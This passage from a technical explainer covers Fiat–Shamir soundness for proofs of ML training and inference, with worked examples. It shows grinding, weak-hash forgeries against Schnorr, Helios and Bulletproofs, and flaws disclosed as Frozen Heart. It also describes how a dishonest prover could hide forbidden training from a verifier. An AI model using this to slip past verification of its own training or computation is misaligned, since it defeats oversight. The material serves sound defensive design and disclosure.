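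The bound holds for ordinary computers. On a large quantum computer, Grover's search algorithm would need about the square root of the usual number of attempts, so the logarithm of $Q$ would count roughly double in the bound. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly claims no security against a prover with such a computer.

### Making each attempt slower

The designer can also reduce the number of attempts a prover can make with a given amount of hardware, usually by requiring it to solve a small proof-of-work puzzle. Before deriving the challenge, the prover must find a nonce whose hash with its commitment starts with $w$ zero bits. This takes $2^w$ hashes on average, and the verifier can check the solution with one. The challenge also depends on the nonce, so each new challenge requires a new solution. Practitioners call these $w$ bits "grinding bits", which is confusing because they make grinding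 harder.

A prover that can compute $H$ hashes now gets only about $H/2^w$ draws, which reduces the numerator of the formula by $w$ bits. With $w=20$ and 1% false steps, the verifier needs about 1,380 fewer checks, and an honest prover computes about a million hashes, which takes well under a second. With $w=40$, the number of checks needed against a prover that can compute $2^{95}$ hashes falls from 9,311 to 6,552. The honest prover then needs about two and a half hours on a machine that computes 120 million hashes a second, or nine seconds on a thousand such machines.

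That is a good bargain next to thousands of repeated training steps, but it doesn't extend much further. At $w=60$ the same single machine would need about 300 years, while hardware on the scale of the Bitcoin network would need a millisecond. A state with purpose-built chips pays much less per hash than an honest company with ordinary processors, and the puzzle has to be easy enough for the company. (A puzzle in Bitcoin's own format would be a particularly bad choice, because here the existing machines would work.)

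### 315 samples or 153

*FlashProve-Next*, a November 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Liang Song, works through such an error budget in detail and with unusual clarity. Song used a proof assistant to check the sample counts. The paper concerns inference, so its numbers don't show how much work it takes to prove a training run.

The scheme has a mode without interaction, which takes 315 samples, and a mode in which someone else supplies the seed, which takes 153. At first sight, an outside seed halves the work. The two modes have different targets, though:

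| | No interaction | Outside seed |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 315 (3 pools of 105) | 153 (3 pools of 51) |
| Soundness error | $2^{-40}$ | $2^{-20}$ |
| Attempt budget | $2^{64}$ | $2^{30}$ |

Of the 54 samples that separate the modes in each pool, 34 come from the smaller attempt budget and 20 from the weaker error target. With an outside seed and an error of $2^{-40}$, each pool would need 71 samples, or 213 in total. Even that allows the provider a billion draws. If an outside seed really limited it to one, the formula would give 41 per pool, or 123. (These figures are one higher than the table above would suggest, because Song reserves half of the permitted error for failures other than an unlucky sample.)

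Both modes assume that at least half of a pool is bad. A provider can skip just under half of the computation in a pool, or replace just under half of the generated words, in every answer, and the proof will still pass. Song defends this threshold by pointing to how providers actually save money. Routing a request to a cheaper model makes practically all of its computation wrong, and under the scheme's accounting rules, so does compressing the weights. Lowering the threshold to 20% takes 981 samples and lowering it to 10% takes 2,073, with the work of proving growing roughly in proportion. At 1%, the same formula would give about 21,700 samples.

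The defence doesn't apply to training, because a state may need only a small part of the run to train on forbidden code and can do the rest honestly.

The division into pools is more useful. If a user sends 10,000 tokens (word fragments) and the model answers with 500, producing the answer takes only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could use a model that needs less computation for the whole answer and stay far below the threshold. Song therefore samples the answer separately. A verifier of training could do the same for a short final phase. If 500 of that phase's 1,000 steps are false, they make up 0.5% of a 100,000-step run but 50% of their own pool, where 135 checks are enough even at $Q=2^{95}$. The agreement would have to fix the pools in advance, and a prover that knew them would presumably put its false steps in the largest one.

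### One false step in 100,000

Pools don't help with an isolated false step, such as the jump left when a prover trains its model without recording it and then inserts the resulting weights into the transcript. In a plain transcript, the evidence of that step is in one place, so a verifier that checks $s$ of the $N$ steps misses it with probability $1-s/N$. Even if the verifier checked 99,999 of 100,000 steps, the prover could find a sample that omits the false step after 100,000 attempts on average.

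Hash-based proof systems avoid this problem by encoding the data with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that any two valid encodings differ in many places. They mostly use Reed–Solomon codes, which treat the data as points on a polynomial and list further points on the same curve. For example, the values 1 and 2 at positions 0 and 1 lie on the line $y=1+x$, whose values at positions 0 to 7 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. Changing the second value to 3 gives the line $y=1+2x$, whose values are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, so seven of the eight positions change.

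It wouldn't be enough to encode the transcript and sample from that, because a false transcript has a valid encoding too. The prover has to encode the outcome of the checks as well. Suppose, as a toy computation, that each of $N$ steps squares the previous value:

1. The prover finds the polynomial $T$, of degree at most $N$, for which $T(i)$ is the value after step $i$.
2. It forms $C(x)=T(x)-T(x-1)^2$. This is zero at $x=i$ exactly when step $i$ is valid.
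3. If all the steps are valid, $C$ is zero at every position from 1 to $N$, so it is a multiple of $Z(x)=(x-1)(x-2)\cdots(x-N)$. The prover computes $D=C/Z$.
4. It evaluates $T$ and $D$ at $8N$ positions and commits to the values with a Merkle tree.
5. The verifier picks random positions and tests whether $C(x)=Z(x)\,D(x)$.

If even one step is false, $C$ is not a multiple of $Z$, and no choice of $D$ makes the two sides equal as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most $2N$ agree at no more than $2N$ positions, a quarter of those available. Each query therefore exposes the prover with probability at least 75%, whether one step is false or all of them are. A query is worth 2 bits, so 52 queries would be enough for $Q=2^{64}$ and 68 for $Q=2^{95}$, against millions of checks in the last row of the table. (Real systems do this arithmetic in a finite field.)

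Joe Kilian showed in 1992 that a prover could commit to a long, redundantly encoded proof with a hash tree and open only the few places a verifier asks for. Two years later, Silvio Micali used a hash to choose the places, so the prover no longer had to interact with a verifier. STARKs, which Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues introduced in 2018, are a practical version of this approach built on polynomials much like the ones above.

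The drawback is that the prover has to express the whole computation as polynomial equations and encode all of it, whereas a spot check only requires it to keep records. In a real proof, $N$ counts single arithmetic operations, and one training step contains an enormous number of them. *FlashProve-Next* compromises by encoding the model's weights but not the intermediate values of the answer. A provider that uses even slightly different weights in a sampled computation fails each of 123 queries with probability at least 45%. The intermediate values are in an ordinary Merkle tree, and there almost half of the computation can be wrong without consequence.

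### How many queries does the code need?

The toy calculation assumed that the prover committed to points on polynomials, but a dishonest prover might commit to a list that follows one polynomial in some places and another elsewhere. STARKs therefore test whether the list is close to a single polynomial. To save work, the verifier tests a random combination of many lists, so it needs a guarantee that if any list is far from every polynomial, the combination is very likely to be far too. Theorems called proximity gaps provide this guarantee, but only up to a certain distance from a polynomial. The larger that distance, the more likely each query is to catch a cheating prover.

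For an eightfold expansion like the one above, the main cases are:

| How far the guarantee reaches | Chance that one query misses | Queries for an error of $2^{-106}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding: only one polynomial is close enough to the list | 56% | 128 |
| Johnson bound: a few polynomials may be close enough | 35% | 71 |
| Capacity: the theoretical limit of the code | 12.5% | 36 |

In 2020, Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved a proximity-gap guarantee up to the Johnson bound, with some loss. Many designers assumed that the guarantee held up to capacity, which let them publish much shorter proofs. In late 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest form of this conjecture. Their result doesn't in itself let anyone forge a proof, but designers who counted 3 bits of security per query can no longer use that conjecture to justify the figure. They have to add queries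 or base their estimate on a weaker conjecture.

A newer version of Song's software requires at least 72 queries, a number he justifies provisionally with the Johnson bound. If only unique decoding holds, 72 queries give an error of $2^{-60}$ per attempt, so for a prover who makes $2^{64}$ attempts the bound $Q\cdot q$ exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Song also ran the software with 128 queries, which meets the target under unique decoding. Proving took 450 seconds with 128 queries and 461 seconds with 100, so in this case the more cautious choice did not make proving slower.

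### Winning one round at a time

The bound $Q\cdot q$ applies to a protocol with a single challenge. Encoded proofs have several, and a prover may be able to attack them separately. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov illustrate this with the one-bit proof from the key-splitting software. A cheating prover can prepare its first message for a challenge of 0 or 1, but not both. Forty sequential repetitions reduce its chance of success in a live exchange to $2^{-40}$.

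When a hash supplies each bit, a cheating prover can retry one round at a time. It prepares a first message that passes if the bit is 0, then computes the hash. If the bit is 1, it changes the message and tries again. Each round takes two attempts on average, so forging all forty takes about 80. Against a live verifier, the cheat would succeed with probability $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. The training run whose checks the prover drew separately for each epoch had the same weakness. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov recommend running the repetitions in parallel. The prover then sends all forty first messages together and one hash supplies all forty bits, so it cannot keep the rounds that succeeded and retry only the others.

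In the worst case, a protocol with $r$ challenges can lose a factor of about $Q^r$ of soundness instead of $Q$. This loss limits the non-interactive proofs of learning in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026). The paper's certificates let any user confirm that a learning algorithm's result is valid, using a modest amount of the user's own data. The paper divides a randomised algorithm into "epochs", each starting with fresh random bits. The soundness loss from the Fiat–Shamir transform grows exponentially with the number of epochs, so the result covers only algorithms whose number of epochs stays constant however long the run is.

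Many protocols do much better than the worst case, and the property that distinguishes them is round-by-round soundness. To prove it, the designer classifies every partial transcript as doomed or not doomed, subject to three conditions:

- A false claim starts out doomed.
- The verifier rejects every complete transcript that is still doomed.
- Whatever the prover sends from a doomed state in round $i$, the next challenge rescues it with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$.

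A successful forger must then get from a doomed state to a safe one at some particular challenge. Each attempt achieves this with probability at most the largest $\varepsilon_i$, so the earlier argument gives

$$\varepsilon\le Q\cdot\max_i\varepsilon_i$$

The forty sequential one-bit proofs fail this test. However the designer defines a losing position, there is some round in which a cheating prover can escape it with probability 1/2, so the bound is useless after two attempts.

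So in a large proof system, extra samples are wasted if any other challenge is weak. At $Q=2^{64}$ and $\varepsilon=2^{-40}$, *FlashProve-Next* needs an error of about $2^{-106}$ in every round except the sampling. Challenges of 128 bits are too short for this, because about $2^{32}$ challenge values would let a cheating prover pass one of the scheme's table lookups. That leaves an error of $2^{-96}$ per attempt and $2^{-32}$ over all $2^{64}$ attempts. Song therefore uses 192-bit challenges.

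By the same formulas, a budget of $2^{95}$ would raise the samples per pool from 105 to 136 and the weight queries from 123 to 159. The other query counts would have to rise similarly, but the 192-bit challenges would still be long enough.

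## What can a prover forge when the hash leaves something out?

When a grinding prover gets a bad challenge, it can only try for another. But if the hash leaves out part of the claim, the prover can read the challenge first and then write the omitted part to fit it. One attempt may be enough, and neither a longer challenge nor more checks will stop this attack. Cryptographers call the version with this flaw weak Fiat–Shamir.

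Suppose the state in the running example claims that it trained only on one data set, which it declares by publishing the data set's Merkle root. The challenge should be a hash of this claim and the transcript's root $R$, but a programmer hashes only $R$. The state trains on whatever it likes, computes $R$ and learns which 500 steps it has to open. Only then does it put together the data set that it will declare. This has to contain the 500 batches it is about to open, and harmless text can make up the rest. All 500 steps recompute correctly and all 500 batches belong to the declared data, while the other 99,500 can come from anywhere. (A verifier that reads the opened batches might still notice forbidden code in them.)

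In the earlier calculation, 9,311 checks were enough to withstand $2^{95}$ attempts, but here they would only force the state to declare 9,311 batches. The bound $Q\cdot q$ doesn't apply, because it assumes the prover has settled which steps are false before the random oracle answers. Here a step is false if its batch lies outside the declared data, and the state declares the data after the oracle answers. If the hash covered the data root, the first undeclared batch in the sample would expose the state.

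### A Schnorr proof in small numbers

The same mistake does more damage in proofs where the verifier checks an equation, because the prover can solve the equation for whatever the hash left out. The simplest example is the Schnorr proof, in which a prover shows that it knows a secret exponent without revealing it.

Let all values be remainders after division by 23, and let $g=2$. The powers of 2 then repeat after 11 values, so exponents are remainders after division by 11. The prover's secret is $x=7$, and its public key is $X=2^7=128$, which leaves 13. An honest proof goes like this:

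1. The prover picks a random number, say $a=3$, and computes its first message $A=2^3=8$.
2. It computes the challenge $e=H(X,A)$. Suppose the result is 4.
3. It computes the response $f=a+ex=3+4\cdot7=31$, which leaves 9, and publishes $A$ and $f$.

The verifier recomputes $e$ and checks that

$$g^f=A\cdot X^e$$

Modulo 23, the left side is $2^9=6$. On the right, $13^4=18$ and $8\cdot18=144$, which also reduces to 6. A prover that didn't know $x$ could guess a challenge, pick $f$ and work out the $A$ that fits, but $H(X,A)$ would then have to match the guess. With a 128-bit challenge, finding such a match is infeasible.

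Now let the programmer leave out the public key, so that $e=H(A)$. A forger picks $A=3$ and $f=5$ at random and computes the challenge. Suppose it is 4 again. The only unknown left in the equation is $X$:

$$X=\left(\frac{g^f}{A}\right)^{1/e}=\left(\frac{9}{3}\right)^{1/4}=3^3=27$$

which leaves 4. (Dividing an exponent by 4 is the same as multiplying it by 3, because $4\cdot3=12$ leaves 1 after division by 11.) The forger publishes $X=4$ as its key, and the check succeeds, since $3\cdot4^4$ and $2^5$ both leave 9. It has proved that it knows the secret exponent of a key that it obtained by solving an equation.

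In this tiny group it is easy to see that $4=2^2$, so the forger could find the exponent. In a group of realistic size the forger couldn't, and the claim to know the exponent would be false. The strong version prevents the forgery because including $X=4$ in the hash gives a new challenge, and the forger's solution no longer fits it.

Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi (2012), in *How Not to Prove Yourself*, describe this forgery and distinguish the weak transform, which hashes only the prover's first message, from the strong transform, which also hashes the statement. They found the weak form in Bellare and Rogaway's 1993 paper on random oracles. The weak form is safe in its original setting, where a card proves its identity under a key that everybody already has, but it fails when the prover can choose the statement.

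### A false election result

Bernhard and colleagues found the weak version of Fiat–Shamir in Helios, a voting system. The Université catholique de Louvain had used Helios to elect its president, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research had used it to elect its board. Voters encrypt their votes, and the system combines the ciphertexts into one encryption of the total. The trustees who hold the private key decrypt only this total and prove that they decrypted it correctly.

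The encrypted total $m$ is a pair of numbers, $C_1=g^r$ and $C_2=g^m X^r$, where $r$ combines the random numbers of all the voters. A trustee with the private key $x$ computes $D=C_1^x$, and $C_2/D$ is then $g^m$. It has to prove that $D$ contains the same $x$ as the public key. The proof is a pair of Schnorr proofs with two first messages, $A$ and $B$, but one challenge and one response:

$$g^f=A\cdot X^e\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_1^f=B\cdot D^e$$

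Helios computed the challenge as $H(A,B)$, so a trustee could choose $D$ last. Take the same key as before, a true total of 3 votes and $r=4$, so that $C_1=16$, $C_2=6$ and the correct $D$ is 18. A dishonest trustee keeps $A=8$ and picks $B=9$ at random. Suppose the hash gives $e=4$, which makes $f=9$. The first equation holds as before, and solving the second for $D$ gives 9 instead of 18. The tally then decrypts to $C_2/D = 6/9 = 16 = 2^4$, so the trustee has a valid proof that the candidate received four votes. Unlike the statement in the Schnorr forgery, this one is false regardless of what the trustee knows.

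In a real election, the false total would be a huge random number rather than a plausible 4. The trustee could ruin the count this way without being identified, but couldn't choose the winner.

A stronger attack does let the trustees pick the winner, if they can learn the random numbers that all the voters used and control one voter. They prepare $A$, $B$, $e$ and $f$ before the election and wait for the other ballots. The voter they control then submits a valid encryption of zero, which adds no votes but changes the combined random number to

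$$r=\frac{b+e\,(m'-m)}{a}$$

where $m'$ is the true total, $m$ is the total they want, and $a$ and $b$ are the exponents of $A$ and $B$. With $a=3$, $b=5$ and $e=4$, setting $r=1$ turns 3 votes into 9, and the proof they prepared in advance is valid.

Bernhard and colleagues also report that colluding administrators could cast a single ballot worth any number of votes. The fix required only that Helios add the missing values to the hash and reject repeated ciphertexts.

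### Frozen Heart

Ten years later, the same mistake was still common. The security company Trail of Bits had written about it in a 2021 blog post, *Serving up zero-knowledge proofs*. In April 2022 it followed with a larger disclosure, *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK*, which named the class of errors Frozen Heart. "Frozen" stands for "FoRging Of ZEro kNowledge proofs", and the Fiat–Shamir transform is at the heart of most such proofs. The company hoped a memorable name would draw attention to the problem, which it believed most people in cryptography and security still didn't know about.

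It listed seven affected software repositories:

| Proof system | What it proves | Affected software | What the hash left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girault's proof | The prover knows a secret exponent (as in Schnorr's proof, but modulo a product of primes) | ZenGo's zk-paillier | The public value that contains the exponent |
| Bulletproofs | A hidden number lies in a given range | ING Bank's zkrp, SECBIT Labs' ckb-zkp, Adjoint's bulletproofs | The commitment to the hidden number |
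| PlonK | A program ran correctly | Dusk Network's plonk, Iden3's SnarkJS, ConsenSys' gnark | The program's public inputs |

Trail of Bits notified the developers on 18 March 2022. By 12 April, ZenGo, Dusk Network, Iden3 and ConsenSys had patched their code and ING Bank had deleted its repository. Trail of Bits could not reach SECBIT Labs or Adjoint.

The severity of the error depends on how the proof is used. Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Girault’s proof of knowledge* describes a forgery like the one in the Schnorr example, except that the forger must also know the prime factors of the modulus. The forger gets a valid proof for a random public value. If that value is just a standalone key, the forger gains little, since anyone can generate a random key honestly and prove knowledge of it. The forgery becomes dangerous when a larger protocol, such as one for joint signatures,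 relies on the proof.

The three Bulletproofs libraries used the hash that the Bulletproofs paper recommended. That hash left out the statement, and the paper was corrected after the disclosure. MITRE's *CVE-2022-29566* (2022), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, therefore concerns the paper and lists no product. PlonK's designers told readers to hash the "transcript" but explained the word elsewhere in their paper, which made the instruction easy to misread, and several teams got it wrong. Many other papers describe only the interactive protocol and add that Fiat–Shamir makes it non-interactive.

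### An amount outside its range

A Bulletproof might show that a hidden payment is between 0 and $2^{32}$. Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in Bulletproofs* gives the forgery in full. The prover commits to the amount $v$ with

$$V=g^v h^\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is random and nobody knows the exponent that turns $g$ into $h$. The prover sends two more commitments, $A$ and $S$, and receives the challenges $y$ and $z$. It then commits to two numbers $t_1$ and $t_2$ that follow from its earlier choices,

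$$T_1=g^{t_1}h^{\tau_1},\qquad T_2=g^{t_2}h^{\tau_2}$$

and receives a last challenge $e$. (The original calls it $x$.) One of the verifier's checks is

$$g^{\hat t}\,h^{\tau}=V^{z^2}\cdot g^{\delta}\cdot T_1^{\,e}\cdot T_2^{\,e^2}$$

The verifier computes the number $\delta$ from $y$ and $z$, and the prover's response includes $\hat t$ and $\tau$. For an honest prover, $\hat t=vz^2+\delta+t_1e+t_2e^2$, so the exponents of $g$ agree on both sides.

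The paper derived $y$ and $z$ from $A$ and $S$, and $e$ from those values together with $T_1$ and $T_2$. $V$ appeared in none of the hashes. A forger therefore begins an honest proof for a permitted amount, say $v=3$, but puts random numbers $t_1'$ and $t_2'$ into $T_1$ and $T_2$ in place of the correct ones. Once it has all three challenges, it computes a new amount

$$v'=3+\frac{(t_1-t_1')\,e+(t_2-t_2')\,e^2}{z^2}$$

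and publishes $V'=g^{v'}h^\gamma$ as the commitment it was supposedly talking about all along. The exponent of $g$ on the right side is now

$$v'z^2+\delta+t_1'e+t_2'e^2=3z^2+\delta+t_1e+t_2e^2$$

which is exactly the honest $\hat t$. No other check involves $V$, $T_1$ or $T_2$, so the whole proof passes.

Suppose exponents are taken modulo 101 and the permitted amounts are 0 to 7. If $z=2$, $e=5$, $t_1=7$, $t_1'=6$ and $t_2$ is unchanged, then $v'=3+5/4\equiv 80 \pmod{101}$. The verifier accepts 80 as a number between 0 and 7. In a real system the forged amount is a random number of about 256 bits, so it almost certainly lies outside the range. A forger who dislikes the amount can start again with new random numbers.

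### Solving for one public input

PlonK is closer to what a proof of training would need, because it proves that a program ran correctly on certain inputs. It works with polynomial equations like those in the encoded proofs described earlier. Some of the inputs are public, and they enter the equation that the verifier checks at a random point $\zeta$ as a weighted sum:

$$p_1L_1(\zeta)+p_2L_2(\zeta)+\dots+p_kL_k(\zeta)=T$$

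Here $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the public inputs, the $L_i$ are fixed polynomials, and $T$ collects everything else in the proof. If the hash that produces $\zeta$ doesn't cover the public inputs, a forger can commit to meaningless polynomials, learn $\zeta$, and work out $T$. The forger then needs public inputs that satisfy one linear equation, so it can choose all but one freely and solve for the last.

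Trail of Bits' *The Frozen Heart vulnerability in PlonK* points out that the attack works only if the verifier accepts public inputs from the prover instead of fixing them itself. But one free input is enough. In a proof of training, the public inputs might be the rules, the model's fingerprint, the data root and a random salt. A forger who never ran the training program could give the first three the values the verifier expects, then set the salt to whatever value satisfies the equation. The salt wouldn't look suspicious, because it is supposed to be random.

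### How widespread was it?

Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) surveyed open-source software for modern proof systems and found 36 weak implementations across 12 systems. Dao, Grubbs and colleagues (2024) said in a talk on this work, *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems*, that they had examined more than 75 implementations, so up to 48% were weak. They devised provably successful attacks on four of the systems: Bulletproofs, PlonK, Spartan (another general proof system) and Wesolowski's proof that a deliberately slow computation has finished. The survey covered public repositories, many of them experimental, so it doesn't measure how often deployed systems have the flaw.

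The omission could have been costly on two blockchains. On Dusk Network, a payment carries a PlonK proof that the coins going in are worth as much as the coins coming out. One of the proof's public inputs is a number that marks the spent coin and looks random even in an honest payment. An attacker could have created a coin worth a trillion DUSK, the network's currency, by using that number as the free input. Dusk Network launched a test network four days after the disclosure and deployed the patch on 11 April 2022. No users' money was at risk, but Dao and colleagues don't know whether anyone carried out the attack, because a forged proof looks the same as an honest one.

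The second case, Incognito Chain, involved real money. Trail of Bits' *A mistake in the bulletproofs paper could have led to the theft* explains why its range proofs mattered. The network hides the amounts in a transaction and checks only that inputs and outputs have equal sums, but it computes these sums modulo a very large prime. If the prime were 101, someone could spend a coin of 5 and receive coins of 50 and 56, because 50 + 56 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101. Range proofs rule out such amounts. An ordinary Bulletproofs forgery yields random amounts, which are hard to balance. Incognito combined several range proofs into one, and in that version an attacker could choose the amounts freely and make the sums agree.

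The network had been running since November 2019. The researchers reported the flaw on 25 April 2023, and the developers proposed a fix the next day and deployed it on 1 May. (The first patch contained a different bug, which briefly took the network down.)

Forged proofs that can't be distinguished from honest ones are a particular problem for training records, which others may want to review years later. If someone discovers in 2030 that the hash left something out, every proof that relied on the same software becomes doubtful, and the stored files don't contain the information needed to identify the forgeries.

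### Other ways to get the hash wrong

In *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov count five kinds of error:

| Error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The hash omits the public statement | Hash all of it, including the public parameters |
| Two different inputs look the same to the hash | Encode the data so that there is only one way to read them back |
| The hash omits an earlier message from the prover | Carry every earlier message into each new challenge |
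| A lucky guess is too likely once the prover can retry | Choose the error target for the number of attempts |
| The prover can win one round at a time | Avoid sequential repetitions, or run them in parallel |

The previous section covered retries and round-by-round attacks. The other two errors can remain in software even when its developers know they must hash everything.

If a program joins its settings end to end before hashing them, a batch size of 12 followed by 3 epochs and a batch size of 1 followed by 23 epochs both become "123". A separator doesn't help if it can also occur inside a value. With "|" as the separator, the list "a|a", "a" and the list "a", "a|a" both become "a|a|a".

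In 2023, key-splitting libraries maintained by Binance, Taurus and Thorchain contained this error. It broke the repeated proof with one-bit challenges described earlier, in which a cheat can prepare each message to pass for a challenge of 0 or of 1, but not both. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov describe how to build the messages so that rearranging the list leaves the hashed bytes unchanged. The cheat hashes the list, reads the challenge bits, and then puts the messages in the matching order. This works whenever the number of zeros equals the number of messages prepared for a 0. With 128 repetitions and 64 messages of each kind, that happens about once in 14 attempts. With the affected libraries, a malicious party could recover the whole shared key from a single signature. A program can prevent this by writing the length of each value in front of it before hashing.

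PlonK's prover sends its messages in a fixed order and receives a challenge after each one. Iden3's SnarkJS, which nearly 5,400 projects on GitHub used, computed most of these challenges from the latest message alone, so a forger could work backwards. The forger would first choose the polynomial that belongs in the third message, which fixed the evaluation point $\zeta$. It would then choose a second message that vanished where it needed, and finally fit the first message to the equation. SnarkJS had this flaw from May 2021 to May 2023. Iden3 patched Frozen Heart in the middle of that period, but fixing that omission did not reveal this one.

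ConsenSys' gnark was also on the Frozen Heart list. In September 2023, an audit of a PLONK verifier not yet in use on the Linea blockchain found that gnark computed a late challenge before adding the last part of the proof to the hash. The maintainers published a fix that October.

The Solana blockchain had two such errors in 2025, in the program that checks proofs about encrypted token balances. In April its developers fixed a hash that omitted some of the values in the proof. In June a researcher reported a second omission, of a challenge that the prover is allowed to choose in one kind of proof. Either flaw could have let an attacker forge proofs for confidential tokens, and Solana switched the program off after the second.

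### What a proof of training has to hash

Trail of Bits reduces the remedy to one rule, which is to hash every public value in the statement and every public value that the prover computes along the way. Applied to a training run, this gives the following list:

| The hash must cover | Otherwise the prover could |
|---|---|
| The rules it claims to have followed | Attach the proof to a different promise |
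| The architecture and number format | Describe the model afterwards in whatever way suits the opened steps |
| The commitment to the training data | Declare the data once it knows which batches to open |
| The initial weights | Claim a fresh start for a run that began with a forbidden model |
| The final weights | Attach the proof to a model that didn't come out of this run |
| The hyperparameters, including the number of steps and the verifier's tolerance | Widen the tolerance until the opened steps pass |
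| The sampling policy, including the number of checks and any pools | Redraw the pools so that the sample misses the false steps |
| A session identifier | Submit the same proof for two runs or two inspections |
| All earlier messages and challenges | Work backwards, as with SnarkJS |

The hash input can include fingerprints of large items instead of the items themselves. The transcript's root already covers some other items, such as the initial weights if they are in the first record. This protects the verifier only if it always opens the first and last records and compares them with the claim, as Lim and Yong always check the first and last chunks of a model's answer.

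Hashing a value also doesn't verify it. It only forces the prover to choose the value before seeing the challenge. The verifier has to issue the session identifier and check for it in the proof, because an identifier the prover made up gives no protection. A hashed tolerance can still be far too loose. Even if the hash is complete, the prover can still grind by trying many combinations of values.

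*VRMaaS* is a current example of such a design, though it applies to a reward model's scores rather than training. Its software hashes data in a fixed order, with a distinct label for each kind. Before drawing any challenge, it hashes the identifiers of the request, the verifier's software and the numerical configuration; the commitment to the weights; a description of each operation; and the prover's messages so far. The request identifier is itself a hash that covers the requester, the prompt, the response, a nonce and the policy in force. A training proof could use the same structure, with a training run in place of the request.

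The paper also compares this with a generic proof that a model computed a certain output. The generic proof remained valid when the experimenters substituted another request, configuration, model commitment, verifier or order of operations, or replayed an old result, because the statement it proved included none of these details. A reduced version of VRMaaS rejected all six attempts. The comparison illustrates that a sound proof can leave out details its reader assumes it covers. However, the experimenters built both systems themselves and used two very small models, so the result is weak evidence about other systems.

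VRMaaS also has gaps of this kind. Its proof starts from numbers that represent the text, but doesn't prove that those numbers came from the text named in the request. The short certificate it can place on a blockchain covers only some of the checks, so a reader who sees only the certificate gets a weaker guarantee.

### What tests and formal proofs can catch

Ordinary tests miss weak Fiat–Shamir because the prover's and the verifier's software leave out the same value, so honest proofs pass. Tampering with a finished proof often doesn't reveal it either. If the public key is left out of the hash in the honest Schnorr proof above, and a tester replaces the key 13 with 4, the right side of the equation becomes $8\cdot4^4$, which leaves 1 instead of 6. The verifier correctly rejects the altered proof, even though the same software accepts forgeries. VRMaaS rejected every altered proof in a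 larger set of tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but most of these tests are of the same type, so they are weak evidence that its hash is complete.

A better test is to change one field of the statement or one earlier message at a time and confirm that every later challenge changes. In the weak Schnorr proof, replacing the key would leave the challenge at 4, which would expose the error. Trail of Bits recommends test vectors, which are published examples of inputs with the correct results, and expects that making them widely available would more or less eradicate the problem. Someone first has to produce them from a correct implementation, and few proof systems have a specification precise enough for that. The company also found that most of the correct implementations it saw came from teams that had their code audited.

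Software libraries can prevent some errors. Merlin, a common one, handles how values enter the hash but doesn't detect missing values. Dao and colleagues therefore developed Decree, which requires the programmer to list all the inputs and challenges in advance and reports an error if one is missing, duplicated or incorrect. Decree won't detect a missing data commitment if the programmer left it off the list.

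Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the software, has a similar limit. Trying to prove that the code matches its specification would have exposed the flaw in SnarkJS, whose challenges didn't follow the PlonK paper, but not the one in the Bulletproofs libraries, because their specification was itself wrong. Finding that error requires trying to prove that the specified protocol is sound even when the prover chooses the statement. Bernhard and colleagues proved this on paper for the strong transform, applied to single-challenge protocols like Schnorr's and with the hash modelled as a random oracle. Song's computer-checked proofs for *FlashProve-Next* concern the sample counts, not whether the hash covers everything. Nor can a proof make up for a requirement that the designers never wrote down, so if the specification doesn't mention inspections, a verified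 program will accept last year's proof again.

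## Can a correctly applied Fiat–Shamir transform still fail?

A correctly applied Fiat–Shamir transform can still fail in some proof systems if the prover may choose the program whose run it proves. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) forged proofs in a standard type of system even though its hash covered every value it should. Their attack works with any hash function and succeeds on the first attempt, so a stronger hash or a larger sample doesn't help. The attack doesn't carry over to a plain spot check of a training transcript. But some systems use cryptographic proofs of this type instead of repeating the steps, and the trainer may well write the code.

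### A hash function has code

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that the hash behaves like a random oracle. In such an argument, the designer fixes the protocol and the program before the oracle is introduced. Arnon and Yogev (2025) point out in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* that the program therefore can't consult the oracle. Nor could anyone write the oracle into a program, because a truly random function has no short description.

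A real hash function such as SHA-256 takes only a few dozen lines of code, which any program can include. This was harmless in Fiat and Shamir's own scheme, where the statement always concerned the square roots of certain numbers. But modern proof systems accept statements about almost any program, including one that computes the same hash function used to select the challenges.

### Counterexamples built to fail

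Cryptographers have known for decades that replacing a random oracle with a real hash function can, in principle, break a secure scheme. Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function, in work whose journal version appeared in 2004. The schemes contain a deliberate back door that opens for anyone who submits a short program that reproduces the oracle's answer. Nobody can write such a program for a random oracle, but when the scheme uses a real hash function, an attacker can submit that function's own code.

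Boaz Barak's 2001 zero-knowledge protocol has a similar escape clause. The prover commits to a string, and the verifier replies with a random number. The prover then shows that either its claim is true or the string is a program that computes this number from the commitment. The second option is there to help prove that the protocol leaks nothing. A cheating prover cannot use it against a live verifier, because the prover would have to write the program before the number exists. But if the number is a hash of the commitment, a cheating prover can commit to the code of the hash function and then prove anything.

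In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm* (2003), Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai applied Barak's technique to digital signatures. They constructed three-message identification schemes that are secure with a live verifier but yield forgeable signatures whichever hash function replaces the verifier.

In 2019, James Bartusek and colleagues gave an example closer to practice. They showed that the Fiat–Shamir version of Kilian's protocol, the ancestor of today's hash-based proofs, can fail no matter which hash function picks the challenges. Their example is still partly artificial, because the Merkle tree has to use a second hash function that they designed for the purpose. In an autumn 2023 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer said that nobody yet had a natural, real-world example.

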